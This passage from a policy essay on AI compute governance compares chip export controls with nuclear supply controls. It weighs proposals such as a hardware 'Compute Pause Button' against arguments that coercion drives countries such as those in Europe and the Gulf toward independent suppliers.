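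Supply controls look less effective in the nuclear case. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp examined gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. He argued that many countries, including fairly poor ones, could build simple centrifuges good enough for a weapons programme with their own engineers and ordinary workshop equipment, so refusing to export advanced parts would not stop them. He concluded that governments had to focus more on why a state wanted a bomb.

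Chips are much harder for a would-be builder to make than weapons-grade uranium. A decades-old centrifuge design still makes weapons-grade uranium, and the amount a bomb needs is fixed, whereas a homemade chip from an old design falls further behind the frontier each year. A workshop cannot make a leading chip, however much it spends. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods on the main nuclear control list, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. Kemp's objection therefore has much less force for chips in the next few years.

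In other respects, chips are harder to control than fissile material. Companies sell millions of them for ordinary commerce, whereas few civilian firms need enriched uranium. Countries can also rent chips over a network, which they cannot do with fissile material. Enriched uranium stays scarce after a state has made some, but a developer can copy a finished model any number of times at almost no cost, so a middle power that fails to buy chips may still obtain a useful model.

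### Replacing threats, needing them or provoking entry

The boldest claim for supply limits is that a government does not need to threaten anyone if a dangerous training run is physically impossible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would apply to every country, including the United States. Chips would be unable to exceed a set amount of computation, a registry would track them, and governments would license sales and limit production. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the system would probably collapse unless all three parts worked together.

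The plan still depends on punishments, since regulators would seize illicit chips and fine data centres, but these are much lighter than sabotage. Some of the hardware it needs does not exist yet, and the chips already sold would lack it. The permitted amount of computation would also have to fall as methods improved. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that no single point of control is likely to last, and recommends several layers, including limits on access to finished models. For a middle power without a chip industry, however, the existing limits need only last until another supplier can replace Nvidia, and none can yet.

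Others think that limits on supply need threats behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses because "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", and a similar argument applies to promises about chips. A government may break its word after it has received what it wanted, particularly once Chinese chips improve. This is the case in the illustration where another supplier appears and a modest punishment makes keeping the promise the better choice again.

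The United States should match the threat to the target. Few people would believe a US threat to sabotage a data centre in Abu Dhabi where American companies keep their chips, so making it would do little to deter. A threat to cut off future chips, aid or defence cooperation is believable, and Miller's work suggests that it can deter a dependent state. But Washington would have to state its conditions publicly, or at least clearly in private. It has told G42 to give up Huawei and become American, and has published no demand that G42 stay away from frontier training.

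A third group argues that limits cause the behaviour they aim to prevent. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "Coercion invites exit", and their best example is satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, responded by building its own system, Galileo. CEPA, a Washington research organisation that works on Europe, thinks the June cut-off sent European and Asian customers towards other suppliers and helped China's open-weight models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a wider move in Washington towards "ad hoc government control", which would make American promises harder to rely on.

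Galileo helps explain why countries want independence, but it is weaker evidence that they will achieve it. Europe already made satellites and rockets, and a navigation system stays useful for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within a year or so. Countries that want independence still need chips, engineers and electricity. So far the June cut-off has led to speeches, funding plans and interest in open models, none of which amounts to building a frontier model.

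This answer will weaken once Chinese factories can make enough chips to export. They could then sell to any buyer that Washington has refused or frightened, and those orders would help pay for the next generation of chips.
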